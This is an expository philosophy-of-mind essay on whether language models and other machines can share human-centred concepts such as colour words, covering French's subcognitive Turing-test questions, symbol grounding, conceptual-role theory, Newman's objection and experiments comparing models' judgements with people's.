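# Human-centred concepts in language and whether a machine can share them

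## What it means for human concepts to be human-centred, and for a machine to share them

A concept is human-centred if its boundaries depend on human senses, memory or interests as well as on the things it sorts. "Red" is the usual example. The surfaces that people call red reflect light in many different ways, and a physicist with no interest in human eyes would have no reason to group them together. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about how much of human vocabulary works like this, and about what follows for someone, or something, without human eyes. Computer programs now use the word "red" fluently, including some that have received only text. Whether they mean what people mean by it depends on what it takes to share a concept.

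### Concepts, categories and conceptions

A concept is a mental capacity, linked to a word, to think about a kind of thing or a property. Someone with the concept "rash" can notice that a rash is spreading, wonder whether a new soap caused it, and hope that it will be gone by Friday. The word's reference is what it picks out in the world, in this case rashes. A category is the set of cases that a particular speaker or system groups under the word. Category and reference can differ because people make mistakes. A man who calls a flea bite a rash includes something in his category that is not part of the word's reference.

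A conception is the set of beliefs, images and examples that one thinker links to a concept. A dermatologist's conception of a rash includes dozens of types with their causes and treatments, while a child's may consist of itching and pink lotion. The two can still talk about the child's rash and understand each other. Conceptions differ between almost any two people, so an odd conception of rashes does not by itself mean that a machine lacks the concept. One of the main disputes is over how odd a conception can be before the thinker no longer has the concept.

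Two concepts can also refer to the same thing but present it differently. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet a person can use both for years and be surprised to learn that they name the same planet. Philosophers call this a difference in cognitive significance. It can lead two people who are thinking of the same thing to misunderstand each other.

### Senses, memory and motives

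The claim that human languages are human-centred is about their vocabularies as a whole. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, describe vocabularies as compression schemes for "capturing the human umwelt". "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as it appears to a species, given its senses and needs. The claim covers at least three kinds of influence, and the evidence for each is different.

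The influence of the senses on human concepts is the easiest to see. The human eye detects colour with three types of receptor, each sensitive to a broad range of wavelengths. Two surfaces that produce the same response in all three look the same, even if they reflect light differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on colour calls such pairs metamers. An animal with a fourth type of receptor could tell apart some of the pairs that people describe with a single colour word.

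Memory is a more speculative source. English has short words for "all", "some", "no" and "few", but needs a whole phrase for "an even number of". According to a generalisation that the linguists Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981, no language has a simple word like these for "an even number of". In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) try to explain such gaps by ease of learning and efficient communication. It is a further conjecture that either of these results from the small size of human working memory.

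The concept of a promise, for example, reflects social motives. A promise lets the hearer rely on the speaker and gives the hearer grounds for complaint if the speaker breaks it. Creatures that never relied on one another's future conduct could still form intentions and make predictions, but they would have little use for a word that distinguishes "I promise to come" from "I will probably come".

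These influences also differ in how widely people share them. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an "absolute conception" of the world, a description that any investigators might reach, however different they were from humans. Hilary Putnam's lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* explains the idea and then criticises it. Such a description would include neither "green", which Martians with different eyes would not recognise as a property, nor "chaste". But on Williams's account, human biology fixes the interests that colour words serve, so all people share them, whereas the interests behind "chaste" belong to particular communities. A concept can therefore be centred on the whole species or on a much smaller group, to which some people are outsiders.

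### Where a concept came from and what it takes to use it

Calling a concept human-centred can mean that some human trait explains why people have it rather than a similar one (a claim about origin), or that a thinker needs that trait to have it (a claim about use). The two claims are easily confused, but the first can be true when the second is false. For example, the foot, as a unit of length, began with human feet, but a laser rangefinder, which has no feet, gives distances in feet.

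Colour is a harder case than length, but something similar may hold. In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) identify each colour with a type of surface reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. They concede that these types would not interest any science unconcerned with human perceivers, but deny that this makes them unreal or subjective. Rubies would have had their distinctive reflectance even if humans had never evolved, although fire engines would not have had it if humans had not evolved colour vision, presumably because nobody would have painted them that way.

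They draw a comparison with the Standard Observer of 1931, a set of figures that colour scientists derived from the way people match colours. Under a fixed light, these figures give three numbers for any reflectance, and two reflectances belong to the same class if all three numbers agree. The classes are based on human vision, but an instrument that measures reflectance and a small program that does the arithmetic can sort surfaces into them without using an eye.

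Dispositionalism, one rival to Byrne and Hilbert's theory, holds that redness is a power to look red to suitable perceivers in suitable conditions, so any full account of redness has to mention those perceivers. The use claim doesn't directly follow from this. "Poisonous to dogs" mentions dogs, but a vet can think about what is poisonous to dogs, test for it and be right about it without being a dog. We need an extra premise to get from "this property involves human responses" to "only a creature with those responses can have the concept", for example that the concept involves knowing the response from the inside.

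Putnam reports an argument from Iris Murdoch and John McDowell about words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel". They argue that a speaker who applies "cruel" to new cases has to identify in imagination with the interests behind the word. Someone who had only studied its use from outside would predict that people call torture cruel, but would be baffled when they described an apparent kindness as a subtle form of cruelty. If this is correct, using the word well requires the motives that gave rise to it. But the argument includes a prediction about where outsiders will fail, which could be wrong.

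### Four grades of sharing

"Sharing a concept" can ask for more or less. From the weakest demand to the strongest, a system might have:

1. the same verdicts: it applies the word to the cases that people apply it to;
2. the same similarity structure: it treats the same items as close together or far apart, so that red comes out nearer to orange than to green;
3. the same reference: the word, in its use, picks out the property that it picks out for people;
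4. the same experience: there is something it is like for the system to see red, and it is like what people have.

The grades are only roughly in order. A grade can hold without the ones above it in the list, and vice versa, as "red" shows.

A machine in a packing plant that lets red apples through and throws out green ones could agree with the human packers on every apple using one filter and one threshold. It would match their judgements about apples but have no similarity structure, because nothing in it places red near orange or far from green.

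People with colour-blindness come close to the opposite condition. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked adults to rank the similarities of all pairs of colours from a set of nine. When colour-blind participants were given only the names, their rankings produced the ordinary colour circle, the ring in which red runs through orange and yellow to green, blue and violet. When they saw the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. So a person can have a normal similarity structure for colour words and an abnormal one for the colours they see. A normal colour circle from a list of words is therefore weak evidence that a person or a program could sort actual paint samples.

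Matching verdicts do not guarantee the same reference either. A detector tuned to one fire-engine paint would agree with people that every engine in the fleet is red, but it would not classify a ruby as red. Its "red" would refer to that paint, if it referred to anything. Conversely, a woman who mistakes a navy coat for black in a dim hallway still means by "black" what everyone else means. Agreement on cases is evidence of shared reference, and it gets stronger as the cases get more varied, but a theory of reference is still needed to explain what shared reference consists in.

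Philosophers disagree most about the gap between reference and experience. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, imagines a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision. The Martian could study rainbows, lightning and clouds as physical phenomena, because they can be investigated from other points of view. But Nagel thinks he would never understand "the human concepts of rainbow, lightning, or cloud". Someone who tells concepts apart mainly by their reference would say that the Martian has the concept of lightning but lacks part of the human conception of it.

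This disagreement is partly about the word "concept", but it is also about what the Martian would get wrong. If he could follow every human conversation about rainbows, draw the right inferences and correct a child's mistakes, then his lack of experience would make no difference to communication, though it might matter in other ways. If he kept making mistakes, they would show what experience contributes.

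We can learn much less from behaviour about the experience itself. Nagel points out that robots could have the functional states that explain human behaviour, and behave like people, yet experience nothing. If a machine passed every behavioural test for "red", we would still know little more about whether it shared our experience of red. Experiments on machines therefore bear most directly on verdicts and similarity structure, and on reference only with the help of a theory.

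### The machines

Text-only models are language models that are trained on text and take only text as input. Lupyan and colleagues explain that the model gets a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error between the prediction and the actual continuation. Learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than counting, but predicting the next word of a medical report or a quarrel in a novel takes much more. Afterwards, the model gets a much smaller amount of supervised training on examples of tasks such as summarising a document.

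A model trained only on text learned whatever it knows about red from people writing about blood, traffic lights, embarrassment and wine. It lacks grounding in the usual sense, which is a link between a symbol and the world that does not run only through other symbols. The people who wrote the text had that link, and part of the dispute is whether the model's indirect connection through them is enough. Text-only models are useful to researchers because anything they get right about colour must have come through language.

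Multimodal models also take in images, sound or other signals. A model that takes in images can link the word "red" to pictures of red things, even though it has no eyes. But the photographs it learns from have already been adapted to human vision by camera makers. An ordinary digital photograph records three values at each point, for red, green and blue light, because that suits human viewers.

A third kind of system has sensors that people lack, such as thermal cameras, radar, sonar, or instruments that split light into dozens of narrow bands. Nagel's bats are similar. They use sonar to discriminate distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as finely as people do by sight, so a bat and a person can keep track of many of the same objects through very different senses. A system that measures dozens of bands could use the Standard Observer to compute the human colour classes from its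 readings. If it formed its own groups instead, it might well separate surfaces that people cannot tell apart.

Psychologists have good tests of what infants, animals and patients with brain injuries understand, but the results may be harder to interpret when any of these machines takes the same tests. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract that has not been peer reviewed, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, a pass means less for a program than for a child, because a child's success on one task is a fair guide to success on related, untested tasks, while a program has to be tested on those tasks too.

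### Whose concepts count as human

A comparison between machines and people also needs a representative sample of people. Blasi, Henrich and colleagues (2022) point out in *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* that English speakers have done most of the research on the human mind, and mostly on other English speakers. English is unlike most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

In their example from the senses, researchers had widely assumed that languages reflect a biological ranking, in which sight is the easiest sense to put into words, followed by hearing, touch, taste and smell. A study of 20 languages ranked the senses by how far speakers agreed on names for what they perceived, and found 13 different orders. Only English fitted the predicted order better than chance, so the supposed biological ranking was largely a description of English.

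The same thing can happen with associations that feel like part of perception. English speakers link "high" notes with high places. Blasi and colleagues report that speakers of Farsi and Turkish, who do not describe pitch as high or low, show no robust link between pitch and height in tasks that don't use language.

When a study finds that a model's similarity judgements match "human" judgements, the model may match only English speakers. A model that differs from English speakers may still be within the human range, because speakers of another language may make similar judgements. The fair question is whether the machine differs from people more than people differ from one another, and answering it requires data from more than one language.

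### Four views of what sharing takes

There are four competing views of what a machine would need to share human concepts. On the embodied view, it would need the traits that gave rise to those concepts, namely a human body and a human way of life. Lupyan and colleagues lean towards the view that the pattern of language is enough, because a system that gets good at predicting what people write also learns the structure of the world as people experience it. On the social view, a speaker shares a concept by joining a language community and accepting its corrections, so a chatbot that has never had a headache might still have the concept "headache". The last view is that most human categories follow divisions in the world that other intelligent systems would find for themselves, which casts doubt on how human-centred the concepts are.

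## The view that sharing human concepts takes a human body and way of life

People who hold the embodied view think that a machine without a human body and a human way of life could at best imitate the use of words like "chair", "up" or "stench". Their arguments draw on a puzzle about rules, a criticism of early artificial intelligence and a theory of metaphor, among other things. The easiest argument to check comes from the cognitive scientist Robert French, who specified the kind of question that would distinguish a machine from a person.

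### Agreement in judgements

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to keep adding two. The pupil continues correctly to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way. The examples alone don't prove him wrong, because any finite run of numbers fits many rules. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil may interpret the explanation in an unusual way too. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

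Explanations end somewhere, and after that people depend on reacting alike to the same training. Wittgenstein concludes that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. He compares this with measurement. Everyone might accept the same definition of a metre, but if people constantly got different lengths for the same table, nothing they did would count as measuring. The agreement lies in what he calls a "form of life". Without it there would be no practice in which anyone could be right or wrong about lengths, but he does not mean that the majority decides how long the table is.

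To share a human concept, a machine must go on applying it as people do. Wittgenstein does not say that only a human body could make this possible. Shared eyes, hands and reactions to pointing probably explain much of why people agree, but a machine might acquire the same dispositions from a huge number of recorded human judgements. The embodied view therefore needs a further claim, that a learner without the body will eventually apply the concept differently from people, like Wittgenstein's pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004.

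Wittgenstein's best-known remark on the subject is "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." It follows a passage about a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions, who has mastered the language and still does not understand the people. Similarly, even if we knew the lion's words, we would not see his point in saying them or why it mattered to him. The remark does not imply that lions and people have no concepts in common, and a lion who said he was hungry might be easy to follow. It also does not fit language models neatly, because the lion's talk would express a lion's life, whereas a language model learned its words from people writing about their own lives.

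### Chairs, prices and zebras

In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that a chair is equipment for sitting, so it presupposes creatures that get tired and have bodies that bend in the right places. If human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs would not work for sitting. Dreyfus also thought that needs determine what people notice. A hungry woman walking through a town sees the bakery without first listing every building and checking it for relevance. A program with a store of facts has to work out which ones matter, and any rule for doing so needs another rule about when to apply it.

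*Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) lists three parts of what Dreyfus called the commonsense-knowledge problem: how to organise knowledge for drawing inferences, how to turn skills into statements, and how to apply the relevant knowledge in a situation. These problems arose in programs that researchers built from explicit facts and rules. They apply poorly to language models, since nobody writes down statements about chairs for a model to search. The point about knees does apply to language models, but it mainly concerns where the concept of a chair came from. A man whose knees have fused cannot sit comfortably in most chairs, but he can still recognise one and offer it to a guest.

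George Lakoff and Mark Johnson extend the argument to abstract words in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They argue that English speakers say prices "rise" because, in bodily experience, adding to a pile or a glass makes the level go up. They ask what "up" could mean to a spherical being that lived outside any gravitational field, and answer that this would depend on the being's culture as well as its physiology. Their example of "in front of" shows the role of culture. If a ball lies between an English speaker and a rock, the speaker says the ball is in front of the rock, as though the rock were facing her. Speakers of Hausa, a West African language, treat the rock as facing away. Both groups' bodies have the same fronts and backs, so a learner has to get this part of the concept from other speakers.

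The spherical being could presumably learn that "rise", when applied to prices, means "increase". If Lakoff and Johnson are right about how people understand the word, the being should have trouble with new extensions of the metaphor, such as the headline "Rents have left the atmosphere". This prediction resembles Murdoch and McDowell's about outsiders and "cruel", and experiments could test it in the same way.

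The psychologist Stevan Harnad posed a different problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argues that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols get whatever meaning they have from the people who read them. His solution is to connect some basic symbols to the world through the senses and build the others from these. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then recognise its first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

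Harnad requires only that enough words have a sensory basis for most others to be derived from them, and the senses need not be human. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) describes Harnad's scale of tests. T2 is Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. T3 removes the screen, so the machine must also look, move and handle objects like a person. Only T4 requires matching blood and nerves. Harnad thinks T3 is the right standard, but French argues that T2 is already too hard.

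### French's rating questions

French introduced such questions in a 1988 conference paper and developed the argument in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He lets the interrogator prepare by polling people from the same culture as the human contestant. She then asks both contestants the same questions, and the one whose answers are closer to the poll's average is almost certainly the human.

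French's first questions use a reaction-time effect. People decide faster that "butter" is a word if they have just seen "bread", because one concept partly activates the other. A machine would have to reproduce the strengths of all such links, including the order of the steps in baking a cake. French expects critics to call this unfair because it has little to do with intelligence, so he switches to questions that look ordinary. The interrogator asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, a computer company, or air-filled bags for walking on water, and of "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear or a film star. French thinks "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind "flub", "thug", "ugly", "blob" and "bog". He thinks "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because "snugly" and "cuddly" outweigh "ugly", which in a child's world recalls the Ugly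 Duckling.

The interrogator can also use ordinary words, asking people to rate purses as weapons, jackets as blankets or dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in them, but French himself would rate them about 4 out of 10. Jokes, lines of poetry and advertising slogans work too. He doubts that anyone could forbid such questions without undermining the test, because questions about analogy and categorisation draw on the same associations.

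The argument has four premises:

1. people build up associations between concepts over a lifetime, and the strengths depend on their bodies and their culture;
2. within a culture, the associations overlap enough for people to give similar ratings;
3. nobody could program all the associations by hand, because there is no end to the possible questions;
4. the only other way to get them is to live a human life in a human body.

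To illustrate how our concepts depend on our bodies, French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Long trousers, bicycles and crowded corridors would mean something different to it, and its ratings would reflect the difference. That seems right, and so does the claim about programming by hand. The other two premises need closer examination.

### How far people agree

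French relied on his own sense of what most people would answer, but there is some evidence that people react similarly to invented words. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) describes a 1929 experiment by the linguist Edward Sapir in which people took an object called "mal" to be larger than one called "mil". According to *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024), such effects are largely the same across languages, though they are weaker in neurodivergent people and absent in very early childhood.

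*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) provides better figures by reanalysing two experiments, each with 60 Italian speakers. In one, participants saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. The researchers measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when everyone makes the same choice, to 1, when people split evenly. The average was 0.87 in both experiments, which for a single item means a split of about 71 to 29. Yet the preferences were stable. When the researchers randomly divided the participants into halves, the halves' preferences correlated at 0.85 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

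So a profile of average answers exists, but individuals often depart from it, which is a problem for French's scoring rule. If a typical person agrees with the majority on seven items in ten, a program that had worked out the majority answers would match the profile better than the person would, and the interrogator would pick the wrong contestant. She would have to watch for suspiciously typical answers as well as odd ones. The Italian pairs were subtle, though, and people may well agree more about "Flugblogs".

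The profile also goes out of date. In 1990 "blogs" was a meaningless syllable that reminded French of bogs and blobs. Since about 1999 it has been an English word for a kind of website, which has almost certainly changed how people would rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a computer company. Human bodies did not change in that time, so at least some of what the ratings measure comes from what people have been reading.

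### Whether a machine has to live the life

The first attempt to answer French's questions without a body, Turney's *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), used a very simple method. His program relied on a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate radios as musical instruments, it counted the pages on which "radios" appeared within ten words of "musical instruments" and divided by the number of pages that mentioned radios. It then scaled the results from 1 to 10. Banana peels got 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10. As a name, "Flugly" got 1 for an actress, 2 for an accountant and 10 for a teddy bear, which is the order French had given.

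Turney compared the program's answers with people's only through an informal survey, and some of the answers have less evidence behind them than they seem to. The search engine found no results for "Flugly", so the program searched for any capitalised word beginning with "Flu". The only match for the glamorous actress was a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. The smells of a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each scored 5, which looks sensible, but 5 was the default when the program found no evidence either way.

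French and Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001), where they tried the program on new questions. They asked 26 students to rate lawyers as various things, and the students put slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks near the top. The program put slimeballs last. Its ratings of first names for a father and for a mother correlated at 0.99, and it rated "John" the best name for both. The program counted which words appear near each other, and the words "father" and "mother" appear in the same texts.

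These failures count against Turney's program, but they give little support to the premise about living a human life. Knowing that John is a man's name does not require a body. The information was in the text, but the method was too crude to extract it. The association between lawyers and slimeballs comes from jokes and insults, which also consist of words.

French and Labiouse have a second reply, which does not depend on how well the program performs. A clever interrogator would try her questions on it beforehand and keep only those it failed to answer like a person. The machine would escape detection only if no questions were left. That may be true, but it changes the claim. French began with a kind of question that a machine without a human life could not answer. The reply requires only that an interrogator can always find some difference, and she could use the same procedure to tell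 a Glaswegian from a Londoner.

French himself later weakened the premise. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, French (2012) imagines that millions of people have recorded everything they see, hear, say and read. He suggests that a machine able to analyse these records might build a network of associations similar enough to a person's to pass the test, even though it had not lived a human life.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a recent language model on French's own items, and the results would be hard to interpret because his questions and preferred answers have been in print for decades. The closest test is by Chen and colleagues, who gave the Italian choices to five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Minerva, a small model trained with Italian as a primary language. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. When both options were invented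 words, the models agreed with individual participants between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Only Minerva, with one of two prompts, was reliably above chance. When the options were real words, the highest agreement was 59.7%. Telling the models to answer as a young native speaker of Italian made no significant difference.

A lack of human life cannot be what held the language models back, although their results at first seem to match French's prediction. Chen and colleagues also report a better score for fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by adding up what it has learned about the overlapping groups of letters in it. FastText has no body either, and even less of a human life than the language models, but it agreed with people 66.3% of the time on the invented options. That is close to the best possible score, since people themselves split about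 70 to 30. The comparison favours fastText somewhat, because the original experimenters used it to choose the items, but the conclusion holds despite this advantage.

A more likely explanation is the way language models receive text, which is in chunks that an automatic procedure selects by frequency, rather than as single letters. GPT-4o receives *mesetta* as "mes" and "etta", and the second part is a real Italian diminutive. It receives *silargloipe* as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which would suggest little to an Italian. Chen and colleagues offer this and gaps in the training data only as possible explanations. There is also evidence that models pick up some associations between sound and meaning. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), a model invented words to suit given meanings, and speakers of various languages could partly understand them. Models understood the words much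 better than the human participants did, although they may have relied on patterns they share with the model that invented the words.

The difference may not show in ordinary conversation. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) bases the claim in its title on an experiment in which 500 people each played a single round. This does not refute French, whose interrogator brings questions that have already been polled and analyses the answers statistically afterwards.

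### Different bodies, shared words

Some of French's questions don't rely on associations. In *Peeking behind the screen* he asks contestants to press their palms together, fold down the middle fingers and try to part the other fingers one pair at a time. The ring fingers will not separate. He also proposes flashing letters at the blind spot of the human eye. These questions are a very good test for a human body, but someone with both hands in plaster would fail the first and still have the concept "finger".

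French accepts the general point, writing that people with disabilities or from other cultures would fail his test and that failing it "is not a demonstration of anything". This makes the test a poor guide to who shares a concept. A woman who has used a wheelchair since childhood may rate kerbs as obstacles, or stairs as places to sit, very differently from her neighbours. They all still mean the same things by "kerb" and "stairs", and can argue about where the council should put a ramp. In such cases, different ratings reflect different conceptions of the same thing. Blind people's use of colour words is a harder case of the same kind.

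A defender of the embodied view can answer that the woman shares nearly everything else with her neighbours. She gets hungry and tired, feels pain, and grew up among people who looked after her. She lacks only one part of a human life, so her case does not show that something lacking all of it could share human concepts. This answer is reasonable, but it turns a yes-or-no requirement into a matter of degree, and the defender must then say which parts matter for which words. Getting tired may matter for understanding "chair", and a sense of smell for understanding "stench", but neither seems to matter for "Tuesday".

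French did not conclude that machines could not understand. He thinks that intelligence needs some layer of unconscious associations but sees no reason why it must be the human one. He compares Turing's test to one devised by philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They agree to certify that a machine can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and albatrosses all fail. In *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012), a computer points out that priests counsel engaged couples without having been married. It argues that priests learn about marriage from years of talking to married people, and that their understanding, though less complete, is good enough to give real insight. French's argument supports the embodied view only if sharing a concept requires the human associations, and he rejects something close to that.

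### When a difference in method counts

A machine might pass all these tests by unfamiliar means. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a language model lacks real competence whenever its method differs substantially from the human one, however well it performs. For example, a model might learn a general procedure for addition that people do not use. They argue that if the procedure works on new sums, the model can add. They see the same bias in linguists who deny that models have any grammatical competence even though the models' judgements of sentences match people's.

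The charge applies to anyone who holds that a system cannot have the concept "chair" because it has never sat down, no matter how it uses the word. It does not apply to French, who based his argument on behaviour. It also does not quite apply to Harnad, who objects that ungrounded symbols have no meaning of their own. His claim is about reference, and two systems could be equally skilled with a word even if it referred to different things for each.

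Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the natural standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They reply that it is a good starting point but should not become a condition that every thinker has to meet. This is persuasive for intelligence in general, but asking whether a machine shares *human* concepts already involves a comparison with people. Their argument still rules out deciding in advance that the comparison must cover how a system arrived at its answers as well as the answers themselves.

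Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating every failure as a lack of competence. The models in the Italian experiment may have failed because they process text in chunks of letters, or because they were asked to name a choice. Hu and Frank, whom Millière and Rathkopf cite, found that models often do better on grammar when researchers compare the probabilities they give to two sentences than when researchers ask which one is better. In the Italian experiment, the models also often contradicted themselves. When told to answer as a native speaker, o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs to only 16% of the items with invented options, whereas tossing a coin would give 25%. With answers that unstable, it is hard to say that the model had non-human associations with *enfi* and *mavinchi*, or any associations at all.

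## The view that the pattern of language is enough

On the view that the pattern of language is enough, having the concept "stamp" consists largely in connecting it in the right way to concepts such as "letter" and "payment". A text-only model has never posted a letter, but its training text contains many sentences in which stamps cost money, stick to envelopes and end up in albums. The view also holds that because people who had these concepts wrote the text, the connections left traces in it, which a good enough learner could recover without a body. This combines a claim about what fixes a concept with a claim about what text contains, and one can accept either claim and reject the other.

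### Meaning as a place in a network

Conceptual-role theory is the philosophical view that a concept is determined by its relations to other concepts. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends this view using the example of postage stamps. A country might make its stamps out of clear glass or make them larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent. Nobody thinks of these cases when learning the word, but people accept them as stamps because someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the set of things a word refers to cannot determine the concept.

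They take another example from physics. The equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people who use it could not say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass still make sense. Logical words may be the clearest case. A symbol means "and" if it gives "true" when both inputs are true and "false" otherwise.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against this view in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It can chat about coconuts but could not pick one out. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only the part of the concept's role that concerns what coconuts look like. People who lived before modern chemistry lacked the part of "water" that concerns hydrogen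 and oxygen, but the word still had meaning for them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, though they think that acting and perceiving much as people do may give a machine the richest understanding.

Some supporters of this view compare a model that learns from text to an astronomer who works out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. The astronomer can do this because gravity produced the movements, and human concepts likewise produced the text. They also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never received any zinc ions as input, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Such cases show that a learner can sometimes recover what is missing from its data, but whether text contains enough to recover a particular concept has to be tested for that concept. According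 to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had given the structural idea a testable form in 1970. They pointed out that a mental representation of a square only has to be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of, say, a taste. It does not have to be square itself. They called this second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing that preserves relations, and "second-order" means that the relations among the representations resemble the relations among the objects, even if no representation resembles its own object. In their experiment, people judged how similar American states were in shape, both from the names and from outlines, and the two sets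 of judgements largely agreed. Similarly, a language model can represent "red" as closer to "orange" than to "green" without anything inside it being red.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell proposed that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. The mathematician Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. He illustrated structure with a map of acquaintances, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. If Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cat, Cat knows Dan, Dan knows Ann and the other pairs are strangers, the map is a ring.

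Four spoons in a drawer also have a relation among them that forms a ring, because anyone can make one up by listing pairs: the first spoon with the second, the second with the third, the third with the fourth and the fourth with the first. The same can be done with any four things, so someone who knows only that *some* relation among certain things forms a ring has learned nothing about them except that there are four. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation, such as acquaintance.

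This is a serious problem for a learner whose only input is text. Suppose it has learned that stamps are "stuck to" letters. If "stuck to" is itself an uninterpreted word, the whole network of words could also describe a network of numbers, given enough of them. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relationships between concepts lets a thinker determine what they refer to. Newman's argument implies that relationships among words alone cannot do this. Piantadosi and Hill could count a word's link to actual coconuts among the relationships, since they allow reference to be part of its role. Their theory would then avoid Newman's objection, but the octopus would still need a way to acquire that link.

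Russell could answer Newman's objection, according to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, because he also held that people perceive some relations. If people can perceive that one event comes before another, a claim about the order of events can be false, however many events there are. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) likewise separates the trivial claim that some suitable relations exist from knowledge of how particular relations are structured. That knowledge is substantial, but someone could have it without knowing what the related objects are.

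The experiments on colour avoid the trivial version by fixing the relation beforehand as how different two colours look. They can then test whether the pattern of differences is enough to tell which colour is which.

### Matching from distances alone

Suppose that two people each rate the differences among three items and hand over the numbers without the names. If every difference is 5, there are six ways to pair one person's items with the other's, and all six fit perfectly. Any two items could be swapped and nobody would notice. With unequal differences, the result is different:

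| First person | Second person |
| --- | --- |
| A to B: 3 | P to Q: 6 |
| B to C: 4 | Q to R: 3 |
| A to C: 6 | P to R: 4 |

A and C are 6 apart, and so are P and Q, so A and C must correspond to P and Q in some order, which leaves B for R. Since A is 3 from B and Q is 3 from R, A must be Q and C must be P.

A pairing's score is the sum of the squared differences between the two people's ratings for each pair of items. The correct pairing scores 0 and the worst scores 18, but pairing A with P and C with Q scores only 2. If the first person had rated both of the shorter distances as 3.5, that pairing would tie with the correct one. So a structure has to be lopsided by more than the error in the ratings to have one best match.

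The rules for "and" and "or" are also symmetrical, since exchanging "true" and "false" throughout one gives the other. A learner who had only the table of combinations could not tell whether it had learned "and" or "or" without knowing which symbol stood for truth.

Even a unique match does not show what the items are. The numbers 3, 4 and 6 could be distances between villages or intervals between musical notes, and the method would pair the villages with the notes. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have matched word representations learned separately from two languages, without a dictionary, well enough to translate between them. Such a match helps someone who understands one of the languages, but Harnad's learner, who understands neither, would have a list of paired words and no idea what any of them meant.

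### The inverted spectrum

John Locke described a version of this problem for colour, in which two people see colours reversed. A tomato might look to one of them the way grass looks to the other, and vice versa. Both learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green", so they agree on every name. They would also agree on every judgement of similarity if the reversal left all the distances between colours unchanged. But if human colour space is asymmetrical, some of their judgements should differ.

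The space of colours is asymmetrical in at least one way, because the most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark. Someone with yellow and blue reversed would therefore find a lemon darker than a sapphire. A reversal of red and green is harder to rule out this way, since vivid reds and greens differ less in lightness.

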